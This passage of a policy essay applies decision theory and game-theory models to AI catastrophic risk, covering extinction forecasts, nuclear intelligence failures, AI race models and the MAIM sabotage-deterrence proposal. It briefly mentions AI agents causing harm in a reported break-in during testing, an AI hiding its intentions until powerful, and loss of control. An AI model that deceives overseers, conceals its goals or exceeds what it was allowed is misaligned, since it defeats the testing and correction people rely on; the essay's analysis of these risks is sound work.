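A weak signal does not move people far from their starting estimates, so much of the argument about AI is about what those estimates should be. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. The organisers paid participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

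The table applies the two illustrative signals to these starting points.

| Starting probability | After an alarm from the weak indicator | After an alarm from a radar-grade sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 0.6% | 79% |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 4.9% | 97% |
| 12% (AI expert at the 75th percentile) | 19% | 99% |

If a precaution is worth taking when the probability of takeoff is above 10%, an alarm as reliable as radar would persuade all three observers to take it, while the weak alarm would not change anyone's decision. Nuclear strategists also start from different estimates of an enemy's intentions, but a confirmed launch would soon make those differences irrelevant, and AI has no signal that could do this.

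The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight Institute, May 2026), they add that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on harm that has already happened.

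A government's decision about a precaution implies a judgment about probability, even if the government never states one. If it refuses a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is acting as though the danger is less than 10% likely, or as though the precaution would not work. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 20%, and if it would make matters worse, no probability of danger can justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case for doubting that some precautions would work. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make matters worse, by making many other systems depend on the same few models and leaving society less prepared when the restrictions fail.

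Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer to wait because they expect dangerous AI to reveal itself early. Organisations, they argue, do not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible that tries to steal them would be switched off and redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. In the terms of the model, they expect a high hit rate and a low *h*. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly fits this expectation, because the failure came to light during testing and OpenAI shut down the prototype. But the agents caused real harm even though nobody had given them an important job. An AI that hid its intentions until it was powerful would also defeat this process. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help to detect it.

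The economist Tyler Cowen draws the bolder conclusion from the same uncertainty that society should go ahead with AI. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he recommends "radical agnosticism" because nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring. He considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that being unable to predict the outcome is no reason to expect a good one. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, the uncertainty would not make anyone feel safe. Estimates based on past events depend on which events one picks. None of a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but by Alexander's account each of about a dozen more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it, which suggests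 a risk near 100%. Listing a hundred possible outcomes and giving each a 1% chance does not work either, because a longer list would make every danger look smaller.

The model supports Alexander's main point that being uncertain about a probability does not make it low. Suppose a minister thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. For this decision, the minister should act as though it were about 15%, which is well above a 10% threshold.

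Alexander is less convincing when he says that we should assign a 50% probability to a statement we know nothing about. The starship might destroy humanity, settle on Venus or fly away, and these cannot all be 50% likely. His rule has the same weakness as the list of a hundred outcomes, because the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Alexander's own 33% estimate for extinction came from thinking about the particular case, and he asked Cowen to give an argument too.

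Cowen has a better argument about costs. He thinks the relatively calm world of recent decades is ending anyway, so refusing AI would not preserve it, and he expects AI to help with other dangers. If so, holding AI back means giving up more than it seems to, which raises *C* and therefore the threshold, but does not lower the probability that AI is dangerous. Cowen also supports AI safety research and has helped fund it, which fits the model because such research is a relatively cheap precaution.

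A burden of proof is a probability threshold for acting. Requiring danger to be more likely than not before anyone acts sets the threshold at 50%, which is right only if the losses from the precaution are half as large as those from the catastrophe. The strictest form of the precautionary principle, which bans a technology until its developers prove it safe, sets the threshold near zero, which is right only if a ban would sacrifice almost nothing. Few people in the debate would defend either assumption about AI.

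### Small probabilities and enormous losses

If the possible loss is the end of humanity, *L* may be so large that *C*/*L* is practically zero. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction could then justify almost any sacrifice. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money.

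Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it shows what to do about AI. Restrictions in democracies might only hand the lead to authoritarian states, and advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Extending the model shows why this matters. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of catastrophe by *a* in one way and raises it by *b* in another. It is then worth taking only if

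(*a* − *b*) × *L* > *C*

When *L* is enormous, whether a restriction is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whether *a* is larger than *b*. If a restriction prevents one catastrophe in a million cases and causes two, a larger *L* increases its expected net harm. With probabilities that small, nobody can tell whether *a* or *b* is larger.

Forecasters' track records do not help much here. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure of finding out who is better, one would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could exaggerate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk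 assessment* (2024) that probabilities make people accountable, since others can check who has predicted AI progress well. That is true of forecasts for the next few years, and a good record on those is some reason to listen to a forecaster, but it reveals little about whether their estimate of extinction risk is accurate.

The comparison with Pascal's mugging does not fit most people who worry about AI, because they do not think the probability is tiny. At 3%, the AI experts' median, a precaution that works is worthwhile if it prevents a loss more than about 33 times its cost, and the loss need not be astronomical to meet that threshold. Critics can still object that the 3% is a guess, but this challenges the estimate rather than how anyone uses it.

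Winter and Bullock say that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on preparation, because even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost a thousand times over. They argue that preparation hardly slows innovation, so *b* should be small. But some other uses of public money also save lives. A large enough *L* would justify a wasteful programme as easily as a good one, so governments still have to compare programmes.

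Disagreement about probabilities matters least when a precaution costs little. If *L* is 100, the median superforecaster should accept a precaution that costs 0.3, and the median AI expert should accept one that costs 2. If the precaution costs 10, only about the most worried quarter of the AI experts would accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor support early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be. They oppose licences for building powerful models, which would cost far more than those measures if the danger is not real.

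## What happens to deterrence when the forbidden act is hard to see?

A government can require its own AI companies to report incidents and punish those that hide them, but it has no such power over a foreign rival. To deter the rival from building a dangerous AI, the government has to find out what is happening in buildings it cannot enter, and the rival has to expect to be found out. Missile warning is a poor guide here because a launch takes minutes, whereas an AI project takes years, uses staff and equipment that could also be used for harmless work, and leaves foreign analysts with mostly indirect evidence.

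The closer nuclear parallel is a secret weapons programme, where the forbidden act is building the weapon. Analysts have to judge how far the work has got and what it is for, and a government that wants to stop it can choose between sanctions, inspections, sabotage and war. Mistakes about such programmes date back to the first atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb drove the United States to build its own through the Manhattan Project, although Germany was nowhere near success. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

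### The record on secret bombs

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. At the end of the Second World War, US agencies thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never happen. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. The historian Vince Houghton, whose book Jackson introduces in *Book Review Roundtable*, blames organisation, because nobody had the central control over intelligence on the Soviet Union that Groves had over intelligence on Germany.

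Researchers who have tried to count such errors disagree about which kind is more common. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount later developed into a journal article, examined American estimates of sixteen countries' programmes. It found that the United States overestimated progress much more often than it underestimated it or got it right, mainly because existing policy distorted the analysis. In *Weapons grade*, Koch puts Montgomery's count at nine overestimates out of sixteen.

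One of Montgomery's examples shows that these estimates are hard to judge even in hindsight. American warnings about a North Korean uranium enrichment programme increased in the early 2000s as relations worsened, and in 2010 Montgomery considered them dubious. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall full of centrifuges.

Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, reached almost the opposite conclusion in Good Authority. He calculated that American and British estimates during the Cold War were right well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Their findings probably conflict partly because Montgomery counted countries that are thought to have tried to build a bomb, while Bollfrass counted individual estimates. A high score on individual estimates can be easy to get. If only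 one estimate in twenty concerned a country that was building a bomb, an analyst who always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time and miss every programme.

Analysts seem to get better at judging nuclear intentions with practice. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) checked nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions, made between 1957 and 1966. Almost 80% of those that could be tested were correct, and accuracy rose from very poor in the late 1950s to very good in the 1960s as analysts learned from their failures. Analysts of AI projects have had no comparable series of failures to learn from.

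Bollfrass also found that intelligence was worse on larger and more complex programmes, and better where international inspectors visited, even if they only checked the accounts of declared facilities. AI development is enormous and has no international inspectors, so it resembles the difficult case in both respects. Imperfect intelligence can still arrive in time. In 1962 the CIA gave no strategic warning that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba, but analysts spotted them before they were operational, which probably improved the chance of a peaceful outcome. However, an article published by the CIA concludes that policymakers often ignored timely and persuasive reports about nuclear programmes, most evidently about Israel's.

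### Iraq in 2003

Intelligence agencies made both kinds of error about Iraq in little more than a decade. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Western agencies missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme, and UN inspectors uncovered its real size only after Iraq's defeat. Analysts did not want to be fooled again, and in October 2002 most American agencies judged that Iraq had restarted the programme. Inspectors reported on 7 March 2003 that they had found no evidence of this, but the United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. The American team that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

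Because Iraq had hidden its work successfully before, a failed search looked like further proof of concealment. This violates conservation of expected evidence, the rule that if finding something would be evidence for a programme, finding nothing must be evidence against one. But it was reasonable to give a failed search little weight. If inspectors would find half of all hidden programmes, finding nothing should only halve the odds that one exists.

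*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who used Iraq to argue that a wrong judgement is not necessarily unreasonable. A general who gives a battle a 70% chance of success and loses may just have been unlucky. Analysts and ministers could still have done better at admitting how uncertain they were. Friedman's tests of about 2,000 national security officials found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident".

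### Why hidden work can bring war

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses game theory to explain how a war like this can start between two rational states. One state decides whether to invest in a weapon that would shift the balance of power sharply in its favour. The other sees imperfect evidence of that decision and chooses whether to attack before the weapon is ready. If the investment would be perfectly visible, the first state does not invest, because it knows its rival would attack, and peace prevails. If the work might stay hidden, the first state may try to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

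An innocent state can become the target. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is building a weapon, and its spies would detect 60% of real programmes. They find nothing. The probability falls to 21%, because of every 100 such rivals, 16 would have a programme the spies miss and 60 would have none. If war would be a fifth as bad for the government as letting the rival finish, it attacks, and 79% of such attacks hit a state that was building nothing. If its spies detected 95% of programmes, finding nothing would reduce the probability to 3%, and the government would not attack.

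The example also explains the model's least intuitive result, that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. If war works well and brings few losses, a government needs less evidence to start one. Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the invasion of Iraq, which American leaders expected to be quick. A state with a weapon programme would have had strong reason to hide it, so Iraq could not easily prove that it had none.

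Their model still assumes that both sides agree about the basic situation. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel dropped that assumption in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010), in which two groups each choose between peace and attack. When both have the same information, more weapons always make peace easier to keep, because attacking becomes less profitable. When each sees the situation slightly differently, more weapons can make peace either more or less secure.

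The reason is that weapons also increase the losses of a side caught unprepared. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side. With few weapons, attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 0.5, fighting when both attack is worth −0.5, and being attacked while peaceful is worth −0.8. Each side then prefers peace unless it thinks the other is more than 63% likely to attack. Now suppose that more weapons lower the last three values to 0.3, −1 and −2. A surprise attack is less tempting, but the victim's losses have grown so much that each side prefers to strike first once it thinks the other is more than 41% likely to attack. The extra weapons would make two governments safer if they were sure of each other, but might not if they had to guess.

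With AI, governments normally have to rely on guesswork. A government that sees a rival's laboratory speed up may think it is a harmless burst of progress, but it cannot be sure that the rival knows it thinks so. Under those conditions, an AI arsenal that would deter an attack if the situation were well understood might instead frighten someone into attacking.

### When better detection backfires

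Better detection does not always help deterrence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) explains why, using a model developed with cyberattacks in mind. Several potential attackers face one defender, who sees a noisy signal of who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions that experts attributed to the Chinese government. The culprits could instead have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another state that had forged the clues.

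Baliga and colleagues found that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them do. The aggressive one becomes the obvious suspect after any attack, so the others can attack with less fear of blame. A state that worries about one notorious rival may therefore miss what its quieter rivals are doing.

Deterrence becomes stronger if the defender detects more attacks without making the culprits harder to identify, raises fewer false alarms, or misses attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. It can become weaker if the additional attacks the defender detects are hard to attribute. Suppose country A is responsible for 80 of every 100 detected intrusions of a certain kind, and the defender retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who is responsible. If a better sensor also detects 40 similar intrusions by others, A is responsible for only 80 out of 140, or 57%, and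 the defender no longer retaliates against anyone.

Too much certainty can do the same harm. In the earlier example, the defender would have punished all 100 cases that were 80% likely to be A's work. Now a new forensic method proves A's guilt in 50 of them but leaves the other 50 only 60% likely to be A's. The defender has better information but punishes only half the cases, so A gets away with 30 of its 80 attacks. A defender that could commit in advance to a retaliation rule would do better, though the best rule does not always call for more retaliation.

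Better detection can also threaten the state being observed. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider two rivals who would both save money by agreeing to limit their weapons. Each needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure the other is complying. But inspections may also help a rival plan an attack by revealing where weapons are and how well they are protected. If catching cheating requires more inspection than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides want one.

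Coe and Vaynman trace this conflict through the superpower rivalry of the Cold War, the arms competition between the world wars, and Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that inspectors who searched his palaces for weapons would also learn how to find him. An AI laboratory would face a similar risk, because an inspector with enough access to check what its chips are computing might also learn how to copy its best model or which building a saboteur should target.

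### Models of an AI race

With AI, the winner's own technology may ruin everybody, a danger that most arms control models leave out. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states each start with a certain research capability and decide how much of it to devote to safety. Devoting more makes a state less likely to win, but makes a disaster less likely if it does. A disaster harms both states equally. The researchers compare what happens when both capabilities are public, when each state knows only its own, and when neither knows even its own.

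If capabilities are public, the states may discover that they are far apart. The laggard then has little hope of winning, so the leader can be careful. Or the states may discover that they are nearly level, in which case both cut corners on safety. In the extreme version, where the slightest lead decides the race, the leader's care depends entirely on the gap. If the rivalry is very hostile (0.9 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and complete safety requires giving up 1 unit of capability, a leader 0.09 units ahead accepts a 90% chance of disaster if it wins, one 0.45 ahead accepts 50%, and one 0.9 ahead accepts none.

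Secrecy is therefore safer than openness only when small leads decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example in which the two are equally safe when a performance lead of 0.1 units gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. If luck plays a larger part than that, openness is safer. They illustrate the pattern with four historical cases.

| Capabilities | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
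|---|---|---|
| Secret | South Africa's bomb: little racing | Intercontinental missiles in the 1950s: intense racing |
| Public | Satellites after Sputnik: intense racing | Non-Proliferation Treaty: little racing |

The missile race is the most instructive of the four cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to make the United States give way. Instead, the United States built its own missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The gap was large, but the United States was the one ahead, so the case fits its category only if we go by what the Americans had believed. All four cases were also chosen to fit the theory's four categories, so they illustrate the theory without testing it.

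*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper from AI developers, cites this work in warning that if developers share test results, competitors may learn that they are falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) favor openness in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their game, two AI companies can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the better of the companies' two models gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety research out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.

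Secrecy makes the cautious outcome harder to sustain. Suppose safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, and a company's internal models stay hidden for six months. A company that secretly stops holding back can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. A longer delay increases the temptation to do this. The leading companies already have such a delay because they use new models internally before releasing them.

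A larger danger does not always produce more caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players already racing to deploy an AI that would give the winner nearly everything. Suppose that whoever deploys it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 100, and otherwise wins a prize worth 10. Deploying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. Letting the rival deploy is worth −20, because the risk of catastrophe is the same and there is no chance of the prize. Each player therefore deploys, although both would be better off if nobody did. If each player stood to lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the figures would be −192 and −200, so deploying would still be better by 8 and both would still deploy.

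Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", and a worse catastrophe enlarges it. A smaller disaster would not stop the race either, because the prize would still be there. This result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy. If a player could expect its rival to hold back, it would compare −12 with 0, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan acknowledges that cooperation is stable in another recent model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, when the players choose before the race starts and the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the value of the lead. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winner's prize.

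*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it less than losing. In one middle range, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

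Pausing makes sense in a wider range of cases when it is uncertain whether superintelligence is possible at all and how much capability it would take. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rival pauses, only the winner's precautions matter, and the loser gets nothing. If racing guaranteed victory and pausing guaranteed defeat, racing would be worthwhile until a catastrophe was 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. If racing only raised the chance of winning from 40% to 60%, it would stop being worthwhile at 1.2 times. Few governments would risk ruin to improve their chances so modestly.

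A state might also try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince other nuclear powers that it would not use advanced AI to destroy them, so that they would not attack first. Promises are weak because any penalty for breaking one may look trivial compared with what a dominant state could gain, and because a government that is sincere today may change its mind, or be replaced, once it has the power. Stronger measures would make it difficult or impossible for a state to abuse its lead, but some depend on technology that does not exist yet.

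Patell and Guest think a rival is much easier to reassure if it has doubts. Suppose it would attack once it saw a 10% chance of being destroyed. If it is sure that AI can provide the power to destroy it and that the United States will get that power, Washington has to persuade it that the chance of abuse is below 10%. If it gives each of those two things only a 50% chance, Washington has to persuade it only that the chance of abuse is below 40%.

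### Which kind of visibility?

The models seem to contradict one another because different things are visible in each. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the other side sees a forbidden act in time to punish it, so nobody commits it. In Fudenberg and Koh's, companies see whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace and can speed up if it is not. In both models, visibility supports a threat. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state learns its position in a race that nobody can call off. It cannot punish its rival for being close behind, so it can only respond by speeding up.

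Tan expects verification to slow the race while research is under way but to make the last stage unstable. A state that learns its rival is years from success can relax or negotiate, but one that learns its rival will finish next month may have to choose between deploying first and attacking.

The models also differ in what is uncertain. In the moratorium model, the technology is uncertain, and no inspector could resolve that. Doubt about who would win makes gambling with safety less attractive. For Patell and Guest, doubt is reassuring because the alternative is certainty that a rival will become dominant. In Debs and Monteiro's model, doubt leads to war because the alternative is certainty that nobody can build without being caught.

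For AI, this makes it more useful to find out early whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit than to find out who is ahead. In practice the two are difficult to separate, because anyone who can measure a laboratory's capabilities well enough to enforce a limit will also know how close the race is.

### A builder who does not know what it has built

Several assumptions of the nuclear models apply reasonably well to AI. A few large players lead the field, keep their best work private, and worry about a sudden shift in power. Other assumptions fit less well. In the nuclear models a state either builds the weapon or does not, whereas AI companies openly build more capable systems every month and the dispute is over how far they should go. A preventive strike can destroy an enrichment plant, but a copy of an AI model may survive on a computer elsewhere.

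Most of the models also assume that every player is known. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of whether to strike a newly discovered rival and found that ten made this assumption. Dam's own model allows for undetected rivals. In that model, once the chance that one of them will act reaches one half, no case for striking first holds up under every possible belief about them. A government that sabotaged the one secret AI project it knew about might only help another that it had not detected.

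The assumption that fits AI worst is that the builders know what they are building. This was not entirely true of nuclear programmes either. Bollfrass notes that even a country's leaders may not know whether they want a bomb or how fast they want it. Edward Teller feared that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and some of his colleagues stayed worried until the test, although their calculations had made it look very unlikely. But the builders knew they were making a bomb and could calculate roughly how much uranium it needed. An AI company, by contrast, may pass the point at which its research begins to accelerate on its own and confirm this only months later.

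Of the models described here, the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues comes closest to this situation, in the version where neither state knows its own capability. That version is never more dangerous than the one where each state knows only its own capability. A state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind cannot tell whether cutting corners would help, so it mostly avoids doing so.

That result is less encouraging because AI developers are unsure about risk as well as capability. In all of these AI models, the players know how much risk their choices create, but real developers have to guess. In the simplified moratorium example, if the risk is 15% and a state knows it, a state that is sure racing would bring victory will race unless a catastrophe would be more than 5.7 times as bad as victory would be good. If the state mistakenly believes the risk is 1%, that threshold rises to 99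 times.

An AI company may not know whether its next model would be safe, which limits what a threat or an inspection can achieve. Even if the company opened every file to its rivals, it could still be unable to tell them. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, knew that he had no nuclear programme, so a sufficiently intrusive inspection could in principle have shown this to everyone else.

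## Could threats of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

A government can threaten to sabotage any work in a rival's laboratory that looks dangerous, even if it can't see clearly what the laboratory is doing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of such threats to deter great powers from racing to superintelligence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

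### Who would threaten whom

In the main version, the United States and China each threaten to sabotage any attempt by the other to gain sole control of superintelligence. An "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) define in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* as fully autonomous AI research and development, most clearly warrants sabotage. Using AI to assist human researchers, as every leading laboratory does, would not set off a response.

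A state would respond in steps. It might start with covert interference in a rival's AI training, move on to open attacks on the project, and in the extreme case threaten targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call this an escalation ladder, and its early steps give the rival a chance to stop.

The proposal also includes measures to make these threats less likely to end in war. States would tell one another which projects they consider dangerous. They would build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would develop ways to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service, and avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that a rival saw it as escalation.

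According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), the original paper predicted that states would behave roughly like this anyway and recommended making the arrangement more stable.

### Acting before the event

Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage under MAIM would come before the event a state fears. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr objects that this inverts Cold War logic. He argues that peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate, which made a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent.

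Detection therefore matters more under MAIM than under MAD, because a state that misses its rival's bid for superintelligence may have no equivalent of the submarines that can retaliate after a nuclear strike. The state also has to detect the bid earlier, from evidence of research, when the rival has attacked nobody and may not yet have built anything dangerous.

Tan gives a formula for what retaliation adds. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy, costs *I* to carry out, and brings losses of *D* if it fails. It pays only if the prize is worth more than

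(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and π is one half, the prize has to exceed 1,020. If secure submarines cut π to one tenth, the prize has to exceed 9,100. Tan's AI race has no such retaliation. MAIM is meant to supply that threat, so that any state that races expects to lose its project.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made MAD work, and they doubt that MAIM has any of them.

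| Feature of MAD | Doubt about MAIM |
|---|---|
| A launch is a clear red line | AI progress is gradual, so no single step demands a response |
| The victim can see the attack coming | Projects may be hidden, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another state's methods |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Nobody knows whether it would survive an AI-assisted attack |
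| Retaliation almost certainly works | A state can rebuild its data centres or train its AI elsewhere |
| The weapons stay under control | People may lose control of an AI |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Governments have not adopted MAIM, and few people know of it |

The left-hand column makes MAD look better than it is, given its history of false alarms and the difficulty of tracing a missile fired from a submarine. Hendrycks and Khoja also answer two of the doubts well. A state that acts first does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim could never prove who did it. But the saboteur still has to act at the right time, and the sabotage has to work.

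### What spies would have to notice

Jason Ross Arnold sets out four obstacles to choosing the right time in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

Arnold first argues that states may watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to count, but better algorithms can advance AI without more of any of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1. According to RAND's *What DeepSeek Means for AI Competition* (2025), it quickly became one of the world's top language models, although it was cheaper to develop and run than its American competitors. Anyone who had judged DeepSeek by its hardware would have underestimated it. Arnold cites a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, as did many leading American developers.

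The episode is good evidence that outsiders can miss a gain in efficiency, but weaker evidence that they would miss a bid for superintelligence, which would probably need far more computing power than R1 did. DeepSeek also released its model to the public, so outsiders did not miss the gain for long.

Arnold also worries about speed, because a laboratory might achieve a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. Advanced AI development is also spread across at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites. Arnold thinks China currently has the easier task, since American laboratories are poorly secured and Chinese ones work closely with a government that is good at catching spies. If he is right, the two sides would not deter each other equally well.

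Finally, spying could make matters worse. The access that lets a spy judge a rival's progress may also let the spy steal the rival's work, so each state has reason to tighten security and spread false information about its progress. Supporters of MAIM face a dilemma, because weaker security lets rivals see what is going on but also makes theft easier. Delaney notes that they might recommend against the strongest level of cybersecurity to preserve this visibility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, also asks whether tight security might do harm by restricting what other countries can see.

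Arnold distinguishes two kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. China might then retaliate. Or the United States might overlook a powerful new design and discover too late that it could no longer resist its rival.

The balance between these errors determines how much evidence a state will demand. Suppose a needless attack costs it *F* and a missed bid costs it *M*. It gains by attacking once the probability of a real bid is above

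*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If *F* is 10 and *M* is 190, that probability is 5%, so 19 out of 20 attacks made at the threshold would be mistakes. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr were describing this kind of danger when they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats in his later essay.

Fear of nuclear retaliation would make a state more careful. If this fear raised *F* to 190, the threshold would rise to 50%. But a rival that knows this has less reason to believe the threat, so whatever reduces the number of mistaken attacks also weakens deterrence.

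### The red line and the circle

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses a checklist of seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line. The state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly, and must have the means and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must exceed the rival's likely gain, and the rival must weigh costs and benefits.

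Abecassis thinks the red line is the weakest part of MAIM. Fully automated research is about the last point at which rivals could react, and he thinks the recursion might then run too fast for them to identify it and respond. Before that point, AI takes over research gradually, so a state could keep advancing without any one step seeming to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. A developer might do this without trying to automate research, because a model that gets better at programming in general will probably get better at AI research too.

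Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections, but this reasoning is circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to respond when its rival crosses the line unless it can tell that this has happened, and it needs the inspections to tell. MIRI suggests that a state could break the circle only by threatening something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unconnected with AI, until its rival let inspectors in. The rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

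### How much sabotage would be enough?

Sabotage might achieve little even if a state detected the bid in time. Abecassis expects most sabotage to delay a project without ending it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. The RAND researchers doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

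How effective sabotage has to be depends on what a state thinks it could win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Now suppose that sabotage succeeds with probability *s* and leaves a lone racer with nothing. A state that expects its rival to hold back will race only if

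4(1 − *s*) > 3

so a 25% chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of their payoffs matters, and the size of the prize changes the result dramatically.

| Value of winning alone | Value to a racer whose project is sabotaged | Chance of success that sabotage needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 25% |
| 100 | 0 | 97% |
| 100 | −100 | 48.5% |

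The second row is close to the situation Abecassis describes, in which superintelligence offers world dominance and sabotage can take away only the project. As Rehman and his colleagues put it, a state that obeys the threat also gives up its project, so it has little to lose by trying. The third row adds a heavy punishment, which strengthens the threat but moves MAIM from denial to punishment and raises the risk of war.

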